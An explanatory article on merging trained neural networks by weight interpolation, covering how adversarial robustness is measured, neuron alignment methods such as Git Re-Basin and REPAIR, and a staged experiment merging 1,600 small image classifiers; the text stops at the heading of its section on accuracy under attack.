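# Interpolating between trained neural networks: effects on robustness and accuracy

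## Weights, interpolation and how robustness is measured

Weight interpolation combines two trained neural networks of the same shape into one by averaging their weights, the numbers stored in each network, position by position. It is a form of model merging, a family of methods that combine trained networks by operating on their weights. Some researchers report that the merged network responds more smoothly to its inputs and is harder to fool with deliberately altered ones. Franke, Heinrich and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin*, found this in small image classifiers, and the effect grew as they merged more networks. They also recorded a loss of accuracy, and likened merging to regularisation, a standard way of keeping a network's behaviour simple.

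If the effect is real and general, it is attractive because averaging takes very little compute, just one weighted sum per stored number, and needs no training data. The usual way to make a network resist altered inputs is adversarial training, which multiplies the compute needed for training and lowers the network's accuracy on ordinary inputs. So it matters how much robustness averaging adds, in which settings, and how much it reduces accuracy. The answers depend heavily on how robustness is measured, since a poor test can make a defenceless network look robust.

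### Interpolating weights

A neural network multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same. The stored numbers are the weights. Training adjusts them to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. Two networks have the same shape if their layers match in kind and size, so that every weight in one has a counterpart in the other. Write A and B for the two complete lists of weights. The interpolated network has the weights

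(1 − λ)A + λB

where λ is a share between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the formula returns A, at λ = 1 it returns B, and at λ = 0.5 it gives the plain average. A and B are the endpoint networks. Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023), in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, use the general version, a weighted sum over any number of networks with shares that add up to 1. They also try negative shares, which carry the result past the endpoints.

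Averaging the weights of two networks that compute the same function can produce a different function. Suppose a network has two weights and multiplies its input x by the first and then by the second. Network A has the weights (1, 4) and network B has (4, 1), so both output 4x. Their average has the weights (2.5, 2.5) and outputs 6.25x, which is steeper than either. Network C, with the weights (−1, −4), also outputs 4x, but the average of A and C has the weights (0, 0) and outputs zero for every input. Averaging weights therefore doesn't guarantee a smoother function. Independently trained networks also seldom average well because different weights can compute the same function.

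Two other procedures have similar names. Averaging predictions means running both networks and averaging their outputs, which gives 4x again in the example. Mixing training inputs means blending two training examples into λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂ and training a single network on the blend. *Interpolated Adversarial Training* (Lamb, Verma and colleagues, 2019) builds on mixup, a method of this kind.

### Small changes to the input

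Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a network classifies correctly. Much of the evidence on robustness comes from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, where random guessing is right 10% of the time.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the network answer wrongly. Under the usual definition of "small", given by Croce and Hein (2020) in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, the attacker may use any valid input within a distance ε of the original. Three norms commonly measure that distance. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues set ε on CIFAR-10 to 8/255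 in ℓ∞, 128/255 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs, their limits are 4/255, 4 and 255 respectively.

A robustness figure means little without its norm and ε, because these limits are not interchangeable. For example, a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and shifting each by 8/255 stays within the ℓ∞ limit but moves the image an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit.

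Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly after a stated attack at a stated ε.

Random noise is a far milder test than an adversarial perturbation of the same size. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explain why with a linear model in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. With 3,072 inputs, weights of size 0.1 and an ε of 8/255, a perturbation that matches the sign of every weight shifts the output by about 9.6. If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel and the typical shift is about 0.17. Training on noisy inputs gives correspondingly little protection against attacks. On handwritten digits, the paper's ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of attacked images, one trained with random noise misclassified 86.2%, and one trained on attacked images misclassified 17.9%.

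Natural shifts are changes in the data that nobody designed to cause errors, such as new weather conditions in street photographs. Adversarial training sometimes helps with them, as Croce and colleagues note, but only with a careful choice of norm and ε. A gain on adversarial tests is not evidence of a gain on natural shifts, or vice versa.

### Four attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, is the simplest attack in common use. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, a list showing for each pixel value whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. It then moves every value by the full ε in the harmful direction:

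x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

This is the worst possible perturbation within the ℓ∞ limit for a linear two-class model, but only an estimate of it for a deep network, because it uses the gradient at a single point.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. After each one, it recomputes the gradient and, if the image is outside the limit, moves it back inside. PGD-10 takes ten steps.

DeepFool searches for the nearest decision boundary, the surface on which two classes have equal scores. For a linear two-class model f(x) = w·x + b, the distance to the boundary is |f(x)| divided by the length of w. DeepFool treats a deep network as if it were linear near the current image, steps to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) reports perturbations about five times smaller than those of FGSM on small networks,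 and at least ten times smaller on ImageNet classifiers. The search is greedy, so it can miss a closer boundary.

AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein, is a fixed suite of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically and use different loss functions. The third searches for the smallest successful perturbation, and the fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes without using gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

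Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack used, and it is only an upper limit on the true value because a better attack may find perturbations that the first one missed. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested one CIFAR-10 network at an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 8/255. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty steps.

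The gap can be much wider. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) trained the same type of CIFAR-10 network separately on ordinary, FGSM-altered and PGD-altered images, and attacked each version in several ways.

| Training images | Clean | FGSM | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.0% | 10.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM-altered | 86.1% | 78.8% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD-altered | 83.3% | 57.0% | 51.9% | 47.2% |

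The network in the middle row has almost no robustness, although it appears the most robust of the three when tested only with FGSM. Teymourian and colleagues attribute this to FGSM's fixed step size. They say training lowers the loss at the exact distance where FGSM lands but leaves errors elsewhere within the perturbation limit.

PGD can also fail when a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1. The gradient of the usual loss then shrinks until the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. This is one form of gradient masking. Croce and Hein found a defended network that kept 79.67% accuracy under their PGD variant with the usual loss but only 40.22% under AutoAttack, their full suite of attacks. Across 49 published defences, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one, and the difference exceeded ten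 percentage points for 13.

Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant can produce this masking without changing any of its decisions. Merging also changes the scale of outputs, as the step from 4x to 6.25x showed, so gradient attacks on merged networks need checking. Lamb and colleagues list three warning signs: an attacker without access to the gradients does better than one with access, one large step works better than many small ones, or PGD with no limit on ε still fails on some images. Franke and colleagues tested their merged networks only with FGSM and DeepFool, so their robust accuracies could well be too high.

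### Adversarial training and its price

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues write adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an input, y for its correct label and δ for any perturbation within the limit. The inner maximum is the attack, a search for the perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed inputs. In practice, each training step runs PGD against the current network on a batch of images, then updates the weights on the altered batch. This training can fail with small networks, and some of those that Mądry and colleagues trained this way ended up predicting the same class for every image.

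The attack accounts for the extra computation. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) explains that K steps of PGD add K backward passes (gradient computations through the whole network) to the one that ordinary training needs. Ten-step PGD therefore needs eleven passes per update, while FGSM needs two. One-step training used to be a poor substitute, for the reason shown in the table, but several corrected versions now work. The best version that Teymourian and colleagues tested reached about 45% under AutoAttack, roughly two points below PGD training on the same type of network.

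This weakens the argument that averaging saves compute, and so does the compute needed to train the endpoint networks. Averaging existing networks takes almost no compute, but training eight networks in order to merge them, as Franke and colleagues did in one stage of their experiment, takes about as much as one round of adversarial training with seven PGD steps.

The loss of clean accuracy is well documented. In Lamb and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the error on clean images from 4.43% to 12.32%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 published robust models with ordinary ones. Where the clean accuracy of an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture was on record, the robust models trailed by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 and 8.5 points on ImageNet at 4/255. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the comparison scores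 75.28% under AutoAttack and 93.6% on clean images, 5.9 points below the best ordinary classifier's clean accuracy.

### Smoothness, margins and barriers

A regulariser is anything that pushes a learned function towards simplicity or smoothness, usually making it fit the training data less closely. L2 regularisation, a common example, adds a term to the loss that penalises large weights.

The Lipschitz constant measures a network's smoothness as the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in input that caused it. In the two-weight example, A and B each have a Lipschitz constant of 4, and their average has a constant of 6.25. The average of A and C has a constant of 0, so it is as smooth as a function can be, but it is useless because its output never changes.

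An input's margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. For example, a photograph of a cat that scores 5.0 for "cat" and 3.5 for "dog", the next-highest class, has a margin of 1.5. If the margin is negative, the network has misclassified the input. A large margin combined with a small Lipschitz constant guarantees that no perturbation below a certain size can change the predicted label.

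Wen, Li and Jia (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Regularization of Adversarial Robustness on Neural Networks*, trained networks against attacks of increasing strength and found that adversarial training acts as a regulariser. Outputs changed more gradually with the input, which raised robust accuracy, but margins also became more concentrated near zero, and more clean images were misclassified by a small margin. If averaging also regularises, one would expect a similar loss of clean accuracy.

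The loss barrier between two networks A and B is the largest amount by which the loss on the straight line between them exceeds the matching weighted average of their own losses. Suppose the correct output for x = 1 is 4 and the loss is the squared error. A and B both have zero loss, but the network with their averaged weights outputs 6.25, so the barrier between them is 2.25², or about 5.1. The barrier between A and C is 16. When the barrier is near zero, no mixture has a loss much above the weighted average for its endpoints.

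### Reading a robustness score

A less accurate network can have higher robust accuracy than a more accurate one. In the invented figures below, P is an accurate network, Q is less accurate but smoother, and R gives the same answer for every image.

| Correct out of 100 images | ε = 0 | ε = 0.005 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 70 | 50 | 2 |
| Q | 60 | 55 | 50 | 15 |
| R | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

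P classifies more images correctly than Q, but most of them lie so close to a decision boundary that a modest perturbation pushes them across. The images Q classifies correctly lie further from the boundary. The two tie at a perturbation size of 0.01, so P does better at 0.005 but worse at 0.03. Q's advantage at 0.03 is real, but it amounts to 15 images in 100.

The relative drop, meaning the share of its clean accuracy that a network loses under attack, gives a different result. At ε = 0.03, P loses 98% and Q loses 75%. R loses nothing because it never responds to its input, and its absolute score is even higher than P's. The relative drop on its own therefore favours networks that have little accuracy to lose, while an absolute score at a single ε does not show the crossing. One needs both measures, preferably over a range of ε that includes zero.

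Franke and colleagues' results show this crossing. Their unmerged networks do better under weaker attacks and their merged networks under stronger ones, with the two tied at an ε of around 0.01.

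## Why averaging independently trained networks usually fails

Franke and colleagues merged networks from separate training runs, and a plain average of such networks is usually far worse than any of them. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) averaged two ResNet50 networks, 50-layer image classifiers that each get about three-quarters of ImageNet's test photographs right. The averaged network got less than 1.4% right.

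Averaging independently trained networks usually fails mainly because the units inside a network have no fixed order. Two networks can learn the same features but store them in different positions, so averaging position by position mixes unrelated weights.

### Swapping two units

A hidden unit is a number that a network computes between its input and its output. Network A below takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and has two hidden units. Each unit is a weighted sum of the inputs passed through ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is a weighted sum of the two units. Network B is network A with its hidden units swapped.

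| | Weights into unit 1 | Weights into unit 2 | Output weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, −1) |
| B | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (−1, 1) |
| Average | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) |

Given the inputs 5 and 2, A's units hold 5 and 2, and its output is 5 − 2 = 3. B's units hold 2 and 5, and its output is −2 + 5 = 3. The two networks also agree on every other input. In the averaged network, both units compute the same sum and the output weights are zero, so the output is always zero.

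The same swap works in any layer, a property called permutation symmetry. Let W₁ be the weights into a layer, b₁ its biases (constants added to each sum) and W₂ the weights out of it. Let P be a permutation matrix, which reorders a list without changing its entries. Replacing W₁ with PW₁, b₁ with Pb₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ leaves the network's function unchanged, because Pᵀ restores the original order before the next layer uses the units' outputs.

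Ainsworth and colleagues calculate that a network with three hidden layers of 512 units has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ equivalent orderings of its units. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues point out in *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) that the usual random starting weights and gradient-based training both treat all units of a layer alike. Ordinary training therefore favours none of these orderings, and independent runs end up with unrelated ones.

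### The conjecture

If the order of units is the only obstacle, then reordering them to match should make averaging work. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) conjectured in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* that, after a suitable reordering, there is almost no loss barrier between the solutions that standard training finds.

Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022), in *REPAIR*, give the formal version, which applies to sufficiently wide networks, meaning those with enough units per layer. It posits a set S of solutions that contains the result of a training run with high probability. For any θ₁ and θ₂ in S, some reordering π of the first network satisfies

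B(π(θ₁), θ₂) ≈ 0

where B is the loss barrier. There are weaker and stronger readings of this, which *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) separates. In the weak reading, the right ordering of a network may depend on its partner. In the strong one, each network has a single ordering that suits all the others at once. The paper conjectures that the two are not equivalent, and the difference matters to anyone who wants to merge more than two networks.

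The early evidence that reordering neurons could remove these barriers was thin. Ainsworth and colleagues report that the original search for good orderings ran for days and removed the barrier only for networks with one hidden layer, trained on MNIST handwritten digits. A second, statistical argument was that barriers between independently trained networks looked just like barriers between shuffled copies of a single network. Ainsworth and colleagues objected that the same would be true if barriers separated all solutions, however they were reordered.

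They also built a pair of networks that no reordering of units can connect without a barrier. Both networks perfectly classify whether a point has x₁ < 0 and x₂ > 0, but one tests x₂ in its first layer and x₁ in its second, while the other does the reverse. Reordering can't move units between layers, so all four possible orderings leave a barrier. This doesn't refute the conjecture, which covers only solutions that training is likely to find, because they chose these weights by hand. Failing to find an ordering that removes the barrier doesn't refute it either, because there are too many orderings to check them all. The conjecture is therefore close to unfalsifiable for networks of realistic size, and it is more useful to ask how low a barrier the known methods can reach.

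### Matching the units

Neuron alignment searches for a good ordering in four steps:

1. Score every pair of units, one from A and one from B, by how alike they are. Activation matching runs both networks on the same images and compares the units' outputs. Weight matching compares the weights that lead into and out of the units, and needs no data.
2. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score.
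3. Put B's units in the order of their partners in A, and reorder the weights that read from them accordingly.
4. Interpolate between A and the reordered B.

The second step is an assignment problem. Picking the best pair first and then the next best can miss the pairing with the highest total score. Suppose A's first unit scores 0.8 with B's first and 0.7 with B's second, while A's second unit scores 0.7 with B's first and 0.1 with B's second. Pairing the two first units leaves the two second units to be paired with each other, for a total of 0.9, whereas the other pairing totals 1.4. Standard methods such as the Hungarian algorithm find the best pairing efficiently.

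Weight matching, the main method in *Git Re-Basin*, looks for the reordering π that maximises the inner product of the two lists of weights, A · π(B), or equivalently minimises the squared distance between them. In the two-unit example, A's first unit and B's second have the same incoming weights, (1, 0), and the same output weight, 1. Each match adds 1, so the pair scores 2. A's first unit and B's first score −1, because the inner product of their incoming weights is 0 and their output weights are opposite. Swapping B's units gives a total of 4, while leaving them in place gives −2. After the swap, B's weights equal A's, so the average is also A.

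Deeper networks are harder to align because reordering one layer changes the best ordering of the next. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that the joint problem is NP-hard, so an efficient exact method is unlikely to exist. Their algorithm finds a good solution, not necessarily the best one. It visits the hidden layers in random order, solving an ordinary assignment problem at each one while holding the neighbouring layers fixed, and repeats this until no layer changes. It always terminates because every change raises the inner product and there are finitely many orderings.

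This took 3 seconds for a small network and 33 seconds for ResNet50. On ImageNet, the merged ResNet50 reached 51.01% accuracy with the full algorithm, which makes repeated passes, and about 7% with only one pass. A third method learns the ordering by gradient descent on the loss of the merged network. It gave slightly lower barriers but required much more computation.

MergeMany extends weight matching to any number of networks. It aligns each network in turn to the average of the others, repeats this until a full round changes nothing, and then returns the average of all the networks. Ainsworth and colleagues merged five MNIST networks this way. Test loss fell to 0.073, from a mean of 0.129 for the five, but test accuracy also fell, from about 98.6% to 98.3%, and training accuracy fell from 100% to 99.5%. One would expect a regulariser to loosen the fit to the training data and lower the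 test loss in this way. Because the merged network made slightly more mistakes on the test set, its lower loss must come from less overconfident probabilities.

For pairs of networks, weight matching removed the barrier on MNIST and, with very wide networks, on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it cut the barrier by 67%. Ainsworth and colleagues list known cases where weight matching fails, including narrow networks, networks early in training, and some trained with an unsuitable learning rate. All these barriers are in ordinary loss, and a low one doesn't guarantee a low barrier in loss under attack. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) also found that accuracy along the line between two aligned networks doesn't always simply dip, but can have small peaks near the endpoints.

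### Variance collapse

Alignment on its own does little for many standard deep networks. Jordan and colleagues aligned pairs of ResNet50 networks by their activations, and the averaged network still scored below 1% on ImageNet. They traced the failure to variance collapse, in which the units of the averaged network vary less across inputs than the same units in the endpoint networks. The collapse gets worse with depth.

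The cause is visible in a single unit of the first layer. Let X₁ and X₂ be the weighted sums that a matched pair of units computes in the two endpoint networks, before the nonlinear function. Both read the same input, so the unit at the midpoint computes exactly (X₁ + X₂)/2. Its variance across inputs is

Var((X₁ + X₂)/2) = [Var(X₁) + Var(X₂) + 2·Cov(X₁, X₂)] / 4

The covariance is the correlation times the two standard deviations. If both units have the same variance, Var, the covariance is corr·Var and the expression becomes

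(2·Var + 2·corr·Var) / 4 = (0.5 + 0.5·corr)·Var

Averaging two units preserves all their variance if they are perfectly correlated and half if they are uncorrelated. Jordan and colleagues found that aligned units typically have a correlation of only about 0.4, so averaging them leaves about 70% of the variance (0.5 + 0.4/2).

The calculation is exact only in the first layer, because the inputs to later layers have already changed. But if each layer kept 70% of the variance it received, ten layers would keep less than 3%, and measurements show a similar decline. In a 35-layer network trained on MNIST, variance fell almost to zero by the last layers. In a VGG network (a plain stack of convolutional layers) on CIFAR-10 and in ResNet50 on ImageNet, it fell more than tenfold. A network can't distinguish its inputs if the activations in its last layers hardly vary from one input to another.

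When a merged network responds less to changes in its input, variance collapse is therefore one possible reason, and not a welcome one.

### Rescaling with REPAIR

REPAIR restores the lost variance after alignment and averaging. For each selected unit or channel (a group of units that apply the same weights at different places in an image), it sets the target mean to the weighted average of the two endpoint networks' means, and the target standard deviation to the weighted average of their standard deviations.

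To reach the targets, Jordan and colleagues insert a temporary normalisation layer after each selected channel, give it the target mean and standard deviation, and run about 5,000 training images through the network to measure the current values. They then fold the scale and shift into the existing weights, so the network keeps its original shape. A simpler version skips the run through the merged network and multiplies each unit by a computed factor. At a correlation of 0.4, that factor is 1/√0.7, or about 1.2. On MNIST, this simpler version kept accuracy above 90% for merged networks of up to 27 layers, compared with up to 6 layers without correction.

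In the main result, the barrier for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, here measured in test error, fell from 16% to 1.5%. The 16% comes from an earlier alignment method by Singh and Jaggi, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. In Jordan and colleagues' own run, accuracy at the midpoint rose from 66.0% to 94.1%, compared with 95.5% at the endpoints. On ImageNet, the barrier between ResNet50 networks fell from 76% to 20%, and midpoint accuracy reached 56.5%.

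That is a large improvement, but a merged ResNet50 that loses 20 points of clean accuracy is still a poor classifier. The correction also makes averaging less attractive, because it needs some training data and the corrected network no longer lies on the straight line between the endpoints. Jordan and colleagues say their results support the conjecture only with the caveat that the corrected network is off that line.

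### Width, depth and normalisation

Wider networks have lower barriers. In *Git Re-Basin*, standard-width networks still had a clear barrier on CIFAR-10 after alignment, while a ResNet20 with 32 times as many channels had none. On ImageNet, doubling the width of ResNet50 cut the barrier after REPAIR from 20.1% to 12.9%. But the trend may not hold at every width. *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, by Zhan, Li and Wu, studied networks with one hidden layer mathematically and found double descent, in which the barrier falls, rises and falls again as width grows.

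For VGG networks of 11 to 19 layers, the barrier between aligned pairs grew with depth, as one would expect if variance shrinks at each layer. With REPAIR, the barrier was small and roughly the same at every depth.

Ainsworth and colleagues reported zero barriers for ResNets on CIFAR-10, while Singh and Jaggi, using a strong alignment method, could not get below 16%. The results differ because the networks used different types of normalisation layer, which rescales activations to a standard size. Standard ResNets use BatchNorm, which at test time applies scales stored during training, so a loss of variance in one layer passes on to the next. Ainsworth and colleagues used LayerNorm, which measures and rescales the activations afresh for every input. Jordan and colleagues compared the two at eight times the standard width. Without any correction, the midpoint of two aligned LayerNorm networks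 scored 90.3% and that of two BatchNorm networks 32.3%. REPAIR raised these to 93.2% and 94.4%. At standard width, however, the unmerged LayerNorm networks were about a percentage point less accurate than those with BatchNorm.

### Very wide networks without alignment

Reordering can be unnecessary if the networks are wide enough. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) averaged very wide networks without reordering them. With VGG-11 at 16 times the standard width, the merged network was on average 1.3 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 than the original networks. Reordering by weight matching increased the gap to 7.0 points.

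Their explanation doesn't require the two networks to have similar units. Write W for the weights into a layer and a for the activations arriving from the layer before, with subscripts for the two networks. The midpoint computes

½(W_A + W_B) · ½(a_A + a_B) = ¼(W_A a_A + W_B a_B) + ¼(W_A a_B + W_B a_A)

The last bracket is the interference from applying each network's weights to the other's activations. In very wide networks it is close to zero, a condition the paper calls reciprocal orthogonality. The two computations then run side by side through the same layers, and the final scores are proportional to the average of the two networks' scores. The effect depends on training as well as width, and it disappeared when Ito and colleagues weakened weight decay, the penalty on large weights.

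Each layer after the first also halves the signal relative to averaging the two networks' outputs. With ten layers and no biases, the merged network's scores are 1/512 of the average of A's and B's. This doesn't change the predicted labels, but it makes the probabilities far too even, which raises the loss. Ito and colleagues correct for it by temperature calibration, which multiplies all scores by one constant, and the near-zero barriers they report are measured after this step. Without calibration, the merged network has a Lipschitz constant 512 times smaller than that of the averaged predictions, but its margins are also 512 times smaller, so it is no more robust.

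*Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai, November 2026) introduced an alignment method based on this idea. The method searches for the ordering of units that minimises interference, rather than pairing similar units. The table gives the accuracy of the endpoint networks and of their midpoint under each method. The method in the last column finds the ordering using activations from unlabelled images.

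| Network and data | Endpoints | Naive merging | Weight matching | Least interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 97.6% | 93.4% | 97.6% | 97.1% |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 87.9% | 72.5% | 82.9% | 85.1% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10, standard width | 86.7% | 60.9% | 80.4% | 87.0% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10, 16× width | 91.9% | 82.8% | 85.3% | 92.0% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-100, 2× width | 65.6% | 37.9% | 54.2% | 64.6% |
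| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100, 32× width | 74.5% | 61.4% | 61.4% | 73.2% |

The VGG-11 result on CIFAR-10 stands out because it needs no extra width. The method also merged networks trained on different data. Merging two ResNet-20 networks, each trained on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, gave 83.3% accuracy on the combined test, compared with 79.5% from averaging their predictions. The merged network had five outputs, each shared by two classes. In those experiments the researchers added the weights instead of averaging them, which avoids the shrinking signal.

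### Networks with a common ancestor

Networks that share part of their training usually need no alignment. Entezari and colleagues note that a low-loss straight line already connects them. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) discusses spawning, which produces such pairs deliberately by training a network for a while, copying it, and continuing to train each copy separately.

Fine-tuning does the same thing on a larger scale. It takes a network already trained on a large dataset and trains it a little further on a specific task. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports much stronger linear connectivity among networks fine-tuned from one checkpoint (a saved set of weights) than among independently trained ones. The copies begin with the same units in the same positions, and brief further training seldom moves them far. Matching units also stay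 highly correlated, so averaging loses little variance. At a correlation of 0.95, the formula above shows that averaging keeps 97.5% of the variance in the first layer.

People can average the networks in a model soup directly, without reordering anything, because the networks share a common ancestor. A common ancestor usually prevents a barrier between networks, but not always, and Ainsworth and colleagues cite work that found one even between fine-tuned networks.

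Another way to give units fixed positions is to build differences between them into the architecture, for example by freezing a random selection of weights at the same values in every training run, so that each unit has its own pattern of fixed connections. Bürgin and colleagues show that this produces the same assignment in every run only if the wrong assignment would require noticeably larger weights. Inputs to a layer often vary in only a few directions, and a unit can then compensate for its frozen weights through its other weights, so units with different frozen weights may still be interchangeable.

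### Transformers

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, allow many changes besides reordering units that leave the function intact. One can also reorder the attention heads in each layer, which pass information between positions in a text or image. All layers read from and add to a shared list of numbers, the residual stream. With suitable normalisation, one can rotate that whole list like a set of coordinates, provided that every weight matrix connected to it is rotated to match.

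Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, used all these symmetries together. They started from weight matching, then adjusted the reorderings and the rotation by gradient descent to lower the loss of interpolated networks near the midpoint. For small image transformers on CIFAR-10, the loss barrier was 1.69 with naive merging, 0.36 with weight matching and 0.00 with the learned version. The barrier was 0.45 when the learned version was restricted to reordering. For a six-layer GPT-2-style language model, the barrier fell from 4.35 to 0.41.

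Learning the alignment takes training data and some computation, though much less than training a network. Aligning the image transformers took 5 passes through the data, compared with 150 for training them. Some architectures may not need the wider set of symmetries. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) finds that reordering is enough for models that send each input through only some of their components.

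In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) transformed both endpoint networks, whereas earlier methods held one fixed. Because reorderings are hard to learn in large models, they kept the ones from weight matching and trained only the continuous changes, such as rotations. Language models with 160 million parameters then had almost no barrier on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. A large image transformer kept more than 69% accuracy on ImageNet along the entire line. A small barrier remained between language models with billions of parameters.

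## An experiment merging 1,600 small networks in stages

Franke and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether merging makes networks harder to fool, and first presented it in 2024 at ESANN, a conference on neural networks. They trained 1,600 small image classifiers, merged them step by step into 200, and attacked the networks from every step. The merged networks withstood strong attacks better than the originals, but weak attacks worse. However, an ordinary penalty on large weights made networks more robust than merging did over most of the range they tested.

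### Merging in pairs

Franke and colleagues trained 1,600 fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, each from a different random seed. In a fully connected network, each unit takes every output of the previous layer as input. Such networks have no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, so they classify photographs much less accurately than convolutional networks. The 1,600 networks have layers of 512 units and one layer of 256, a design based on the fully connected networks in *Git Re-Basin*.

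They then merged the networks in pairs over three stages, reducing the 1,600 originals to 800, then 400, then 200. In each merge, they used weight matching to reorder one network's units to fit the other's, then averaged the two networks with λ = 0.5. In preliminary tests, the choice of which network to reorder made no statistically significant difference.

A network from the third stage is therefore a plain average of eight originals with their units reordered. MergeMany also returns a plain average, so the two methods differ only in how they reorder the units.

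Each original network contributes to only one of the 200 final networks, so those 200 are statistically independent. This is an unusually large sample for work on merging. Ito and colleagues, for example, averaged their main results over three merges.

### The objection to MergeMany

Franke and colleagues object that MergeMany aligns each network to an average of the others, which may lie outside any low-loss region. In the first round, most of the other networks still have their units in the original order, so their average is close to a naive merge and probably classifies badly. Aligning a good network to such an average is unlikely to give a useful ordering. In the first stage of the pairwise scheme, both networks in each pair are working classifiers.

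The problem should get worse as the number of networks grows. With four networks, MergeMany aligns each one to the average of the other three. With eight, it aligns each one to the average of the other seven, in which each network's features have a weight of only one seventh.

The results fit this account. Franke and colleagues used both methods to merge the same 1,600 networks in groups of four and eight. The pairwise scheme gave higher test accuracy at both sizes. MergeMany's accuracy fell sharply when the group size rose from four to eight, while the pairwise scheme's accuracy held up and became only slightly more variable.

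Crisostomi, Fumero and colleagues (2024), in *C^2M^3*, also found that MergeMany performed poorly on CIFAR-10. They merged five networks at a time and compared MergeMany with their own method, which chooses the unit orderings of all five networks jointly. The table gives test accuracies with and without REPAIR, the correction that restores the lost variance of a merged network's units. EMNIST is a dataset of handwritten characters.

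| Network and data | Naive merging | MergeMany | MergeMany with REPAIR | Joint ordering | Joint ordering with REPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, EMNIST | 3% | 86% | 86% | 87% | 87% |
| ResNet, EMNIST | 4% | 3% | 3% | 27% | 60% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 37% | 50% | 40% | 69% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 10% | 57% | 11% | 62% |

MergeMany did nearly as well as joint ordering with the fully connected network, but no better than naive merging with the ResNet trained on handwriting. On photographs, before REPAIR, it produced a poor ResNet and a VGG-16 that did no better than guessing. Franke and colleagues write that their findings contradict the good results for MergeMany in *Git Re-Basin*. The differences across these tests help explain the conflict, because *Git Re-Basin* showed those good results only for fully connected networks on MNIST, the kind of network and data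 in the first row of the table.

From the second stage on, the pairwise scheme aligns networks that are themselves merged, and these may also lie outside a low-loss region. *The Non-Local Model Merging Problem* (2024) reports a case in which a merged network fell outside a minimum of the loss even after alignment. The scheme also can't undo a bad match from the first stage, because once two original networks are merged, any later reordering moves their matched units together.

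Indirect matches are a further source of error. Aligning networks B and C to A also pairs B's units with C's. *Harmony in Diversity* (2024) compared these indirect pairs with the pairs found by matching B and C directly, and found that mismatches compound as the number of networks grows. Crisostomi and colleagues also saw mismatches accumulate when they used the matching method of *Git Re-Basin* to map a network to a second, then to a third and finally back to itself. The network ended up with its units in a different order, in a different low-loss region.

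Judging by the number of alignments, Franke and colleagues' scheme seems to need less computation than MergeMany, though they describe it as needing more. Merging eight networks in pairs takes seven alignments, while MergeMany performs eight in every round.

### Accuracy under attack

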